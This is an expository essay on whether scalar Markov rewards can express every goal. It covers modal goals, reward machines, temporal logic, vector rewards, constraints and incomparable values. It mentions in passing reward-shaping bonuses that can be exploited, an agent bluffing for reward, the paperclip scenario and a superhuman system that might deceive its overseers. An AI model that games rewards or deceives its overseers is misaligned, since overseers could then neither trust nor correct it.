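An agent can perfectly follow the instruction "You should always be able to return to the start state" without ever going back. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal, after the philosophers' term for facts about what is possible or necessary. For example, the Eiffel Tower is brown, but it is a modal fact that someone could have painted it green.

A modal reward depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities, which determine what is possible. Suppose a robot exploring a house gets −1 for entering any room it can't get out of. It gets −1 for entering the cellar if the door locks behind it, but no penalty in a house with the same rooms and a normal cellar door. For any one house, the designer can work out which rooms are traps and write an ordinary reward that penalizes them, but no single ordinary reward works for both houses. Skalse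 and Abate prove that the same limit applies to every modal goal whose ranking of policies actually depends on the environment, and the proof follows almost directly from the definitions.

They argue that listing the traps by hand goes against the spirit of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to work in environments that nobody has mapped. Modal goals could also help with safety. A robot that learns in an imperfect simulation has more room for error if it is told to avoid places from which it could quickly get into danger, rather than only the danger itself.

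Skalse and Abate sketch an algorithm for such goals but leave building and testing it to future work. While learning its main task, the agent also learns V(s), an estimate of how well it could get back to the start from state s if it tried. The algorithm multiplies the main reward by tanh V(s), which is 0 when V(s) is 0 and approaches 1 as V(s) grows, so the agent earns nothing in states with no way back. The agent can learn V without making the trip each time, because Q-learning can estimate the value of a policy that the agent isn't following.

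This sketch makes modal goals weaker counterexamples to Sutton's statement of the reward hypothesis, because the agent still maximizes the expected sum of a scalar, which part of the system computes from what it has learned about the environment. Modal goals do refute the idea that a designer can write down a fixed reward for each state and action and use it in every environment.

### Adding memory to the state

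The usual way to handle history-dependent goals is state augmentation, which means adding a record of the relevant history to the state. In the two-door example, the state can include Bob's previous action, and the reward can be 1 whenever the new action differs from it. For "always move in the same direction", the state only needs to include the first move. A language model that reads all the text so far already has this kind of record in its state.

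An agent with a cautious goal needs to track its total reward so far, and Haskell cites several methods that add this total to the state. In the square-root example, the new reward for each step is the increase in the square root of the total. When the total is 0, the sure option gives a reward of 2 and the toss gives 1.5 on average. When the total is 16, the sure option gives about 0.47 and the toss gives 0.5 on average. The agent therefore makes the right choice in both cases by maximizing an ordinary expected sum. Abel and Ho mention related "stock-augmented" methods for goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

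This works because these cautious goals satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and violate only temporal γ-indifference. It doesn't help with modal goals. The robot could see exactly the same things on its way to the cellar in both houses, so it couldn't work out from a record of its history which kind of door it was about to go through.

Adding memory also makes learning harder. The puddle grid has six cells, and a running total from 0 to 100 turns them into 606 states, each with its own values to learn. If the state includes the whole history, the agent almost never returns to the same state, so it can't simply reuse what it learned there. Abel and colleagues also note that adding memory changes their problem, which is to find what a reward can express when the states are already given. This is a fair objection for an engineer who can't change the states, but a weaker one against Sutton,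 who never said what the states had to be.

If defenders of the hypothesis can always add more history to the state, the hypothesis reduces to the claim that goals satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and it no longer gives much reason to expect that agents can learn those goals.

### Reward machines and temporal logic

A reward machine adds a small memory that the designer specifies. It has a finite number of memory states, rules for moving between them when certain events happen, and a reward for each move. Two memory states are enough for the walker who minds only the first puddle:

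| Memory | Event | New memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Puddle | Wet | −2 |
| Wet | Puddle | Wet | 0 |
| Dry or wet | Goal | Run ends | +10 |

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so that standard algorithms work. The agent then learns about pairs of a cell and a memory state, and the puddle grid has at most 12 such pairs. Earlier methods typically learned separate values for each memory state, whereas *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) treats each pair as one state, which makes the values more compact.

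*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) points out that a machine with finite memory can't count without limit. Suppose a robot must return exactly as many tools as it borrowed. The machine that tracks the loans needs a memory state for each possible number of tools on loan, so 11 states are enough if at most 10 tools can be on loan, but no finite number is enough if there is no limit. The paper proposes a kind of machine that can count.

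Designers can also make a reward machine's functions too powerful. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) criticizes an earlier design in which each reward could be any function of the whole trajectory, because such functions make the machine itself unnecessary.

Linear temporal logic describes a run with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A formula is true or false of a whole run, and a policy's score is the probability that its run satisfies the formula. "Always move in the same direction" is written as "always up, or always down, or always left, or always right".

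Temporal logic can also express absolute prohibitions. Suppose a policy has a probability p of entering a fire at every step, forever. If p is 0, the policy satisfies the formula "never enter the fire" with probability 1. If p is even slightly above 0, the agent will almost surely enter the fire eventually, so that probability drops to 0. Under a discounted penalty of 1 for entering the fire, the expected penalty is p/(1 − γ(1 − p)). With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.001, that is about 0.01, and it shrinks smoothly to 0 as p does. No Markov reward or reward machine can produce the sudden drop. It is doubtful that designers should want it, because the formula treats a risk of 0.001 per step as no better than a risk of 0.5.

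Temporal logic can't express degrees of success. If the environment and the policies are deterministic, every policy scores either 0 or 1, so no formula can rank three policies as best, middle and worst. Linear temporal logic also can't express modal goals, because its formulas describe only what happens in a run. Skalse and Abate note that computation tree logic can express many claims about what is possible.

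### Goals that no score for a run can express

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to specify a goal and proves, for every pair, whether each can express all the rankings of policies that the other can. Reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express rankings that the other two can't. Average reward, for example, isn't affected by what happens only early in a run, so it can't rank a policy higher for reaching a goal sooner.

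All three are special cases of a more general method, which gives each complete run a number and maximizes the average. Even this method can't express every goal. Suppose a courier has to be on time with a probability of at least 0.5 and gets no extra credit for being more reliable. To favor punctual runs, the designer has to give them a higher number than late ones, but then a policy that is on time 90% of the time scores higher than one that is on time 60% of the time. More memory doesn't help, because a single run doesn't show how often the policy is on time. The designer has to compute the policy's average score first and then apply the threshold to it.

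If there are finitely many possible runs, any ranking of gambles over runs that this general method can't express violates continuity or independence. Subramani and colleagues therefore ask whether such goals are reasonable. The courier's goal is easy to doubt, since customers presumably care about the difference between 60% and 90%, and the threshold may just be a term in a contract.

Subramani and colleagues did not study how hard each method is to use, but they suspect that the most expressive ones are impractical in general. Some of their results also depend on unlimited numerical precision. For instance, a designer could in principle choose rewards so that every run has a different total, and then work out the entire run from its total. On a real computer, many of those totals would round to the same value.

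### Reward as a notation

Abel and Ho suggest treating reward as notation for a preference ordering over policies. On this view, a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the goal unchanged. The two-door task then shows a limit of one notation rather than a confusion in Alice's goal.

A notation that can express more goals can be harder for an agent to compute with. According to Abel and Ho, average rewards and some risk-sensitive goals express more than Markov rewards and still allow dynamic programming, while goals that rank several objectives in strict order of priority express more but don't allow it.

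Notations for the same goal can also differ in how well they guide learning. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston Marathon in under four hours and tries to stay motivated by improving on the previous day's time. If improvement earns a bonus and getting slower carries no penalty, the runner can collect bonuses forever by alternating slow and fast days. The bonus is safe only if getting slower loses as much reward as getting faster earns. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved more generally in 1999 that extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged only if they take the form of a difference between the scores of successive states.

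Abel and Ho speculate that any account of goals that relates to experience will reduce to some kind of preference relation. If they are right, reward is one way to express such relations, and a designer whose goal doesn't fit reward can look for another way to express it.

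## Several objectives and one number

Designers usually want several things at once, such as speed, safety and low cost, and they can combine these into one reward with a weighted sum. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to *Reward is enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that this loses too much. They don't object to reward maximization itself, but they want the reward to be a vector, a list with one number for each objective.

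### A choice that no weights select

Suppose a heating system has three programs and serves two bedrooms. Each night, it earns a comfort score from 0 to 10 for each room.

| Program | North room | South room | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the north room | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Heat both weakly | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat the south room | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If the north room has weight w and the south room has weight 1 − w, the programs score 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). For every w, either 10w or 10(1 − w) is at least 5, so the balanced program never wins. Yet neither of the other programs is better for both rooms. All three are on what economists call the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on one objective without being worse on another. As Vamplew and colleagues point out, weights can't select an option where the front is concave. The front is concave here because the balanced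 program lies below the straight line between the other two. If the balanced program scored 6 for each room, it would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

But the system could toss a coin each night to choose which room to heat. Each room would then average 5, which is better than 4. If the residents care only about averages, they lose nothing when the weights exclude the balanced program.

The objection is stronger if every night has to be tolerable. Suppose nobody can sleep in a room that scores below 4. The coin toss then keeps someone awake every night. A weighted sum of the two scores can't express this goal, but a scalar reward equal to the lower score each night can. Under that reward, the balanced program earns 4, while the other programs and the coin toss earn 0.

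The balanced program also matters if the designer can't use randomness. Szepesvári (2020), in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, notes that randomness is hard to defend in many applications. If a website chooses at random what each customer sees, people will ask who is accountable for the result and whether anyone can reproduce or explain it. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers help with reproducibility, but not with accountability or explanation.

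Suppose the goal is to make the lower of the two rooms' averages as high as possible. Heating only one room scores 0, since the other room averages 0, but the coin toss scores 5. No reward for a night's temperatures can produce this ranking, because the expected reward of a toss always lies between the expected rewards of the two programs it chooses from. More memory doesn't help, so this goal is a more serious problem for the reward hypothesis than the balanced program is.

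### Changing priorities and the general case

A vector also makes it easier to adapt when priorities change. Suppose the person in the north room goes on holiday. A system that has learned both rooms' scores can switch at once to the best program for the south room, but one that has learned only the equally weighted averages, 5, 4 and 5, can't tell which program that is. Vamplew and colleagues call this multi-policy learning, because the agent learns about policies for other possible goals while it pursues its current one. They expect it to matter most for agents that keep learning over a long time. This is a good reason to learn from a vector, but it doesn't count against Sutton's hypothesis, because the new priorities amount to a new goal that a different scalar reward can express.

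Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton treat problems with several objectives as special cases of maximizing a scalar. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar problem is the special case, because a scalar is a vector with one entry. A method that handles any number of rewards can therefore handle one, but a method for one reward can't necessarily handle several.

They are right about the mathematics, but an agent with a vector still needs a rule for turning it into a choice. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the main methods for handling several rewards combine them into a scalar objective and look for the best policy under it. This only partly supports Silver and his co-authors, because that objective need not be an expected sum of rewards. The lower of two averages, for example, is a single number that no reward for a night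 can express. Sutton's hypothesis requires each policy's score to be the expected sum of a signal that the agent receives along the way.

In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues proposed one framework for problems with a single objective and problems with several. They argue that even single-objective problems can benefit from multi-policy learning, because it gives people more control over how an agent behaves.

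The 2021 reply also goes through the abilities in *Reward is enough* and accepts that a scalar is sufficient for knowledge, learning and imitation, and for the beginnings of language. It disputes this for social intelligence and the full human use of language, where a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust. Many such conflicts could be expressed as a weighted sum of objectives, so the examples don't show that a vector is necessary. The difference is clearer in game theory, where games with scalar payoffs always have a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, but games with vector payoffs may have none.

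### Several drives in one animal

If intelligence needs vector rewards, animals should show signs of them. Vamplew and colleagues argue that evolution selects only for reproductive success but has produced animals with many separate drives. Even for salt, animals have several signals, from taste receptors, the gut and sensors that track the concentration of the blood. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours or days, and Vamplew and colleagues conclude that no single signal could combine the two.

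That conclusion doesn't follow. If the state includes both pain and hunger, a fixed scalar reward function can give more weight to pain in one state and to hunger in another. The same answer applies to their point about the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that may value food and drink on a common scale. They object that the relative values change with hunger and thirst, but a reward that depends on the state of the body can change in the same way, as Barto's example of the hungry rats showed.

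*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* is critical of the reward hypothesis overall but agrees that having many drives does not by itself defeat it. It also cites newer evidence for separate signals. Individual dopamine neurons seem to convey errors about different features rather than one uniform error, and simulated agents with several competing "selves" have done better than agents with a single reward in complex, changing environments. These findings suggest that separate signals help a limited learner, but they don't show that the learner's overall goal is a vector, since Singh, Lewis and Barto's agents also learned better from rewards that differed from the measure of their success.

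### Keeping trade-offs visible

*Reward is enough* presented the pebble collector that founds a corporation as a hopeful example, but Vamplew and colleagues find it alarming. They compare it to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make paperclips, enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. In their more ordinary example, software agents trade a household's solar power. Such an agent might earn more reward by bluffing, but its owners and neighbors would not accept that.

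They propose that designers keep the objectives separate. The system learns a set of policies that covers the possible trade-offs, and an overseer selects one. After an incident or a routine inspection, the overseer can select another policy without retraining the system. Suppose a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damaged products. A system with separate objectives can recognize that it doesn't know which trade-off people want, and shut down or ask. If there is no time for that, it can act and report the trade-off it made. A system with a scalar reward can report only that its action had the highest expected total.

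The advantage of a vector reward is that people can see the trade-off between objectives and change it after training. The vector doesn't make an agent cautious by itself. An agent that maximizes both pebbles and paperclips would be no safer than one that maximizes only pebbles, and a designer who remembers to include human safety can also include it in a scalar, as a penalty. Vamplew and colleagues concede that being able to see and change the trade-off may not be enough for a superhuman system, which might deceive its overseers or reason in ways they can't follow. Their safety argument holds even if the reward hypothesis is true, because a scalar reward that expresses a goal perfectly can still be hard to inspect.

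### Only weighted sums preserve the whole ranking

Skalse and Abate considered goals that rank all policies by their expected returns on several reward functions. They proved that if a scalar Markov reward gives the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. So if no set of weights works, no other way of combining the rewards into a scalar Markov reward will either.

This is because returns are linear in ρ, the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. If two policies have the same return on every objective, the goal ranks them equally, so the scalar reward must too. The scalar return can therefore change only when the return on at least one objective changes. Apart from an added constant, which doesn't affect the ranking, the only linear functions with this property are weighted sums of the objectives' returns.

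The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about groups of people. Suppose that each member's preferences over gambles fit a utility function, as do the group's, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate replace the people with reward functions and the outcomes with trajectories. They needed a new proof because an environment can have infinitely many trajectories, and its policies can produce only some of the possible gambles over them.

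The two theorems can support opposite conclusions. Someone who finds Harsanyi's conditions compelling has a reason to combine objectives in a weighted sum, while someone committed to a different way of combining them has a reason to abandon scalar Markov rewards. Skalse and Abate take the second view and apply their theorem to four common kinds of goal.

| Goal | How it ranks policies | When a scalar Markov reward can express it |
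|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first objective, with later ones only breaking ties | The objectives all agree, are exact opposites or never distinguish policies |
| Worst case | By the lowest return on any objective | The same objective has the lowest return under every policy |
| Thresholds | By how many objectives reach their thresholds | No threshold separates any two policies |
| Constraint | By the first objective up to a threshold, then by the second | The objectives agree, no policy exceeds the threshold or no policy falls short of it |

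In all the exceptions, the goal barely involves a conflict. But the theorem is about the whole ranking of policies, and a designer may need only the best one. Suppose a delivery robot puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties. The park route scores 10 for safety and 5 for speed, the canal route 10 and 2, and the main road 9 and 30. The correct order is park, canal, main road.

A lemma in *VSPO* (2026), a paper on controlling the behavior of trained models, shows that with finitely many options, a large enough weight on the first objective gives the right option the highest score. Here the weight on safety has to exceed (30 − 5)/(10 − 9) = 25. With a weight of 26, the park scores 265, the main road 264 and the canal 262, so the best route wins but the other two are in the wrong order. A weight of 29 puts all three in the right order.

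No weight can correct the ranking of every policy, because policies can be random. Suppose the robot takes the main road once in a thousand trips and the park otherwise. Its average safety is 9.999, so this policy should rank below the canal. But even with a weight of 1,025, it scores 10,254 against the canal's 10,252. A larger weight would fix this case, but the same problem would return for a policy that takes the main road rarely enough.

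Agents can still learn many of these goals by other methods. Skalse and Abate suggest that if the goal is a smooth function of the returns, an agent can estimate each return separately and adjust its policy in the direction that increases the function's value. A smoothed version of the worst-case goal would meet this condition.

### Constraints

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximizes one expected return while keeping others above fixed levels. For example, a government might try to keep the economy productive while limiting the spread of a virus. Such goals are natural to state. Designers often try to convert the constraint into a penalty or bonus with the right weight.

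Szepesvári calls this the "scalarization fallacy". In the simplest example in the post, an inspector receives a reward of −1 for each parcel opened and has to open at least half of them on average. The best policy is to open each parcel with probability 0.5. Suppose a bonus for each parcel opened replaces the requirement. If the bonus is below 1, the inspector opens none, and if it is above 1, the inspector opens all of them. At exactly 1, every policy is equally good, including never opening a parcel, so the right weight permits the best policy but doesn't select it. A reward for alternating could get an inspector who remembers the previous parcel to open every second one, but smugglers would soon notice the pattern.

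One solution is to keep changing the bonus during training. It rises when the inspector opens too few parcels and falls when the inspector opens more than necessary, while the policy adjusts more slowly. When Szepesvári simulated the reverse, with a fast policy and a slow bonus, the policy kept swinging between opening everything and opening nothing. According to the post, nearly all published learning methods that use two speeds also make the policy the faster of the two.

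*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) extends this approach to a broad class of goals that depend on how often a policy takes each action in each state, including constraints and learning from an expert's example. It shows that no fixed reward function can express these goals, but that an agent can pursue them by playing a game in which it maximizes a scalar reward that an opponent keeps changing. Satinder Singh co-wrote both this paper and *Reward is enough*.

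Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis "appears to be limiting" for problems with constraints. He still recommends prioritizing the single-objective problem, because methods for solving it turn out to be useful parts of methods for harder problems.

Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the axioms. In their example, an agent chooses twice between actions L and R. Its goal is to maximize average r₁ while keeping average r₂ at or above 0. The histories LL and RL each yield r₁ = 1 and r₂ = −1, while RR yields r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1.

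| Gamble | Average r₁ | Average r₂ | Meets the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL or RR, with equal chances | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| LL for certain | 1 | −1 | No |
| Even chance of the first gamble or RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Even chance of LL or RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The agent prefers the first gamble to LL because LL breaks the constraint. If each is mixed equally with RR, both mixtures meet the constraint and the agent prefers the one containing LL, a reversal that violates the independence axiom.

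The goal also violates continuity. The remaining history, LR, yields 0 and −1, so an even chance of LR or RR averages 0 on both rewards. This gamble meets the constraint and ranks below the first gamble in the table but above LL. Continuity requires some mixture of the first gamble and LL to be exactly as good as the LR/RR gamble. But any chance of LL pushes the average of r₂ below 0, so every such mixture is worse. In their published version, Bowling and colleagues use RR as the worst option and say it breaks the constraint, which it doesn't, but using LL instead repairs the argument.

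Constraints can express some tasks that a scalar Markov reward can't. One such task requires Bob to lock one door and open the other. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves an abstract version of it with two rewards. In the door example, locking a door earns 0 on both rewards, while opening one earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second. With γ = 0.9, a policy is acceptable if its returns are at least 2 on the first reward and at least −8 on the second. Locking both doors returns 0 and 0, which misses the first threshold. Opening both returns 10 and −10, which misses the second. Opening just one returns about 5 and −5, which meets both thresholds.

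Miura proves that enough rewards with thresholds can pick out any set of acceptable deterministic policies, as long as none of them has the same ρ as an unacceptable policy. The proof excludes the unacceptable policies one at a time, so it can use as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. A designer who followed it would have to know in advance which policies were unacceptable, much as the trivial recipe for rewarding a policy requires knowing the right action in every state.

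### Objectives with different discounts

Adding objectives together can also go wrong when they discount the future at different rates, as in Pitis's example of an agent that keeps postponing work. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent's plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
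| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 = 3.18 |

The third plan looks best every morning, so the agent plays every day and ends up with the worst plan of the four.

Pitis shows that the problem isn't specific to these numbers. Suppose that each objective satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, the axiom that the postponing agent violates. We want a rule for combining objectives that meets three conditions:

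- The combined preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- If every objective is indifferent between two plans, so are the combined preferences.
- The rule works for any set of objectives and gives each of them some influence.

No such rule exists except in very small environments. Harsanyi's theorem requires the combined value to be a weighted sum with fixed weights. If two plans are equally good for work but not for play, the combined preference between them comes entirely from play, so a day's delay must halve its strength. If two plans are equally good for play but not for work, a day's delay must multiply the strength of the preference by 0.9. The combined preferences would therefore need a discount factor that equals both 0.5 and 0.9. A weighted sum would work if both objectives had the same discount factor.

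A household robot could face the same difficulty if it served a married couple and one of them was more patient than the other.

The remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor after each step. If both weights start at 1, after a day of play they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68. The agent therefore goes to work, as it had planned. Storing the current weights in the state takes only one extra number per objective and makes the reward scalar and Markov again.

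The drawback is that the first day's preferences govern all later days. After 30 days, the weight on play has fallen to about a billionth, while the weight on work is still about 0.04. Pitis objects that a generation shouldn't have to carry out its ancestors' preferences, and proposes letting the weights drift back toward the agent's current ones. In one calculation, the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day off. With moderate drift, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this schedule is worth 3.105, slightly less than the 3.200 for working every day after the first.

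### Whether these goals are coherent

Bowling and colleagues reply to all such examples that vector rewards express more only by violating at least one axiom. How strong this reply is depends on which axiom is violated. Different discounts violate only temporal γ-indifference, and a little memory solves the problem. A lexicographic goal violates continuity, which is hard to call a mistake if someone puts safety before any amount of speed. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) give up completeness in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, where an expert may judge two trajectories incomparable.

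The reply is strongest against constraints on averages. A taxi that drives recklessly on half its trips and very cautiously on the others can meet a limit on average risk, but the caution doesn't help the passengers on the reckless trips. A designer who cares about every trip should score each trip, and a reward can then express the goal. If the concern is a total, such as a fleet's emissions over a year, the designer can score the whole year. In both cases, the constraint on an average was probably a convenient substitute for what the designer wanted.

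Fairness is harder to dismiss. Suppose the two residents have to decide about a single night, and heating one room is as good as heating the other. Independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than heating the north room. The residents may still prefer the toss because it gives them equal chances, and this doesn't seem confused. A defender of the axiom can answer that being cold after losing a fair toss is a different outcome from being cold because the system favors the other room. That restores independence, but the reward must then depend on how the system chose as well as on the temperatures. If defenders may redescribe the outcomes whenever a preference violates independence, they can make any preference satisfy it, and the axiom no longer distinguishes coherent goals from incoherent ones.

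## Values that resist a common scale

A weighted sum of objectives needs an exchange rate between them, such as how much warmth in the north room makes up for a cold south room. Some philosophers argue that certain values have no correct exchange rate. If they are right, a scalar reward can't express some sensible goals, because those goals violate completeness, the axiom that for any two gambles, either one is better or the two are equally good.

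### Incommensurable and incomparable

Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures the value of both. They are incomparable, in the usual sense, if neither is better and they aren't equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz uses the words interchangeably, but Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, distinguishes them because incommensurable things can often be ranked. For example, probably no unit measures both justice and mercy, yet a state's policy of proportional punishment does more for its political legitimacy than a parking officer's mercy in not writing a ticket. Incomparable things, however, are always incommensurable, since a common unit would rank them.

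Chang thinks incommensurability is enough to undermine expected utility theory, because the theory presupposes a unit of value. That doesn't seem to follow, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives the unit from the ranking, as with the chocolate, apples and bananas. The reward hypothesis therefore doesn't need a common measure of justice and mercy in advance. It does need a ranking of every pair of gambles, so the threat to it is incomparability rather than incommensurability.

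### Two careers

Raz gives the example of someone who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist and finds that neither career seems better. The careers aren't equally good either. Suppose the law firm raises its offer by $1,000 a year. Law with the raise is better than law without it, so if law and music were equally good, law with the raise would also be better than music, and it doesn't seem to be.

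Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Duncan Luce had already published a similar argument about preferences in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa.

Giving each career a single score can't capture these judgments. If neither law nor music is better, both must have the same score, say 50, and any raise that improves the law job would then put it above music. A small raise also distinguishes incomparability from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two cans of soup will take whichever comes with a coupon, but someone who can't compare two careers may still not prefer the one with the raise.

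Raz argues that some relationships depend on refusing to set a rate of exchange. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. In Raz's view, believing that companionship and money are incomparable is part of being capable of such a relationship. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because it would mean that anyone who took the money was acting against reason. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on social conventions. The example is also weaker evidence against the reward hypothesis than the example of the two careers, because a designer could penalize an agent for making or accepting such offers.

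### Parity

Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good, but she denies that this makes them incomparable. She asks us to imagine someone who recognizes only "better" and "worse". This person would call two identical bowls of ice cream incomparable in taste, overlooking the possibility that they taste equally good. Chang thinks the rest of us may have overlooked a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

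Chang's main argument for parity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are so different that it seems wrong to call them equally creative. Suppose there is a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that runs from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. She holds that a small difference in one respect can't turn comparable things into incomparable ones. If we go back up the series one step at a time, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo.

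In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Similar steps would prove that a man without hair isn't bald, since losing a single hair never makes anyone bald. Chang denies that "comparable" is vague, but Elson finds her defense unsuccessful.

Completeness fails whether the careers are incomparable or on a par, because in both cases neither is at least as good as the other. The difference matters more for whether someone can justify a choice. Chang says a person "picks" between equally good options, having enough reason for either, but only "plumps" for one of two incomparable options, with no reasons left to guide the choice. She thinks a justified choice requires some comparison, which parity would provide. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker standard, which allows any option that isn't worse than another and doesn't require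 a complete ranking.

### Several utility functions in place of one

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of utility that allows some pairs of options to be unranked. He considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, because he found it inaccurate as a description of people's preferences and hard to accept even as a standard for what those preferences should be. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the theorems, which was false as stated but holds under a stronger continuity assumption.

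Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved a more general result. If preferences satisfy the other standard axioms, with a suitable form of continuity, a set of utility functions represents them. A gamble p is at least as good as a gamble q exactly when

E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in the set

If gamble p has higher expected utility than gamble q under one utility function but lower under another, neither gamble is at least as good as the other.

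Two functions are enough for the careers. Suppose u₁ puts more weight on security and u₂ puts more on artistic fulfillment.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 3 |
| Law with the raise | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| Music | 4 | 7 |
| Teaching music | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Coin toss between law and music | 6 | 5 |

Both functions rank the law job with the raise above the one without it. But u₁ ranks both law jobs above music and u₂ ranks music above both, so neither career is better, with or without the raise. Many other options can still be compared. For example, teaching is better than the coin toss, though it is incomparable with law and with music.

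A designer who wants a single number has to combine the two functions. With weight w on u₁ and 1 − w on u₂, law scores 3 + 5w and music scores 7 − 3w. Law scores higher if w is above 0.5, and music scores higher if it is below. At exactly 0.5 they tie at 5.5, but the raise lifts law to 5.65 and breaks the tie. No weight therefore reproduces the original judgments.

This may do little harm in a single choice. If both functions have some weight, the option with the highest mixed score is allowed by Sen's rule, because no other option is better on both functions. The harm comes when an agent acts on a preference that isn't part of the goal. With w = 0.6, law scores 6 and music 5.2, so a career-planning assistant with this reward would use resources to move a contented musician into law.

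The set of functions also gives an answer to a puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose a musician can also get a small raise, which brings the values of music to 4.2 and 7.1. A coin toss then determines what each of two tickets is worth.

| Ticket | Heads | Tails | Average u₁ | Average u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Law with a raise | Music with a raise | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Y | Music | Law | 6 | 5 |

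However the coin lands, X doesn't yield a better career than Y. But X has the higher average on both functions, and Hare also thinks one should take it, though philosophers still disagree. Anyone who sees no reason to prefer X has to give up independence or transitivity as well as completeness, because those two together imply that X is better.

If we give up continuity instead of completeness, we get Hausner's lists of numbers, which rank outcomes in dictionary order. Comparing the careers in the table on u₁ first puts law above music, 8 to 4, and no increase in u₂ could change that. A duller law job that scores 8 and 2 would rank between them. Any chance of music pulls the average of u₁ below 8, so every gamble between law and music is worse than the dull job, while law for certain is better. Continuity would require some gamble to be exactly as good as the dull job, but none is. The ranking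 is still complete, so someone who puts security absolutely first always knows which option is better, unlike someone who can't rank the two careers.

### Whether choices reveal a ranking

One reply builds on Sutton's remark that people make such trade-offs all the time. The person with two offers will take one of them, and that choice seems to show which offer they rank higher.

Neuroscience gives some support to the idea of a common scale. According to Haas's *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind*, the central idea of neuroeconomics is that the brain uses value as a "common currency" for options that seem incommensurable. Researchers infer these values from people's choices and then compare them with neural signals. They have found, for example, that people value a larger payment less when it requires harder mental work. But they infer the values using standard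 economic principles, so the method isn't well suited to finding gaps in a person's ranking. A brain could also compute one number to settle a hard choice today and a different number for the same choice tomorrow.

A choice doesn't show that a ranking guided it. Someone might take the law job because it is better, because they picked between equals, or because they plumped for one of two incomparable options. A single choice looks the same in all three cases, but repeated choices can differ. If law is clearly better, the person should keep choosing it. If the careers are equally good, even a tiny raise in one should lead the person to choose it. If they are incomparable, the person may choose either one, with or without the raise.

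A defender of the reward hypothesis can insist that a person always chooses what they rank highest at that moment. But then the ranking can change from day to day while the person's goal stays the same, so the ranking is a poor statement of the goal.

### Money pumps

Another argument is that gaps in a ranking can cost people money. Suppose the lawyer with the raise switches to music, which is permissible because music isn't worse. The lawyer later switches back to law without the raise, which is permissible because it isn't worse than music. This job is worse than the original on both functions, so the lawyer would pay $500 to get the $1,000 raise back. The lawyer then has the original job but is $500 poorer, and the cycle can begin again. Philosophers call such a cycle a money pump. With a complete and transitive ranking, switches that are never for the worse can't lead to a worse job.

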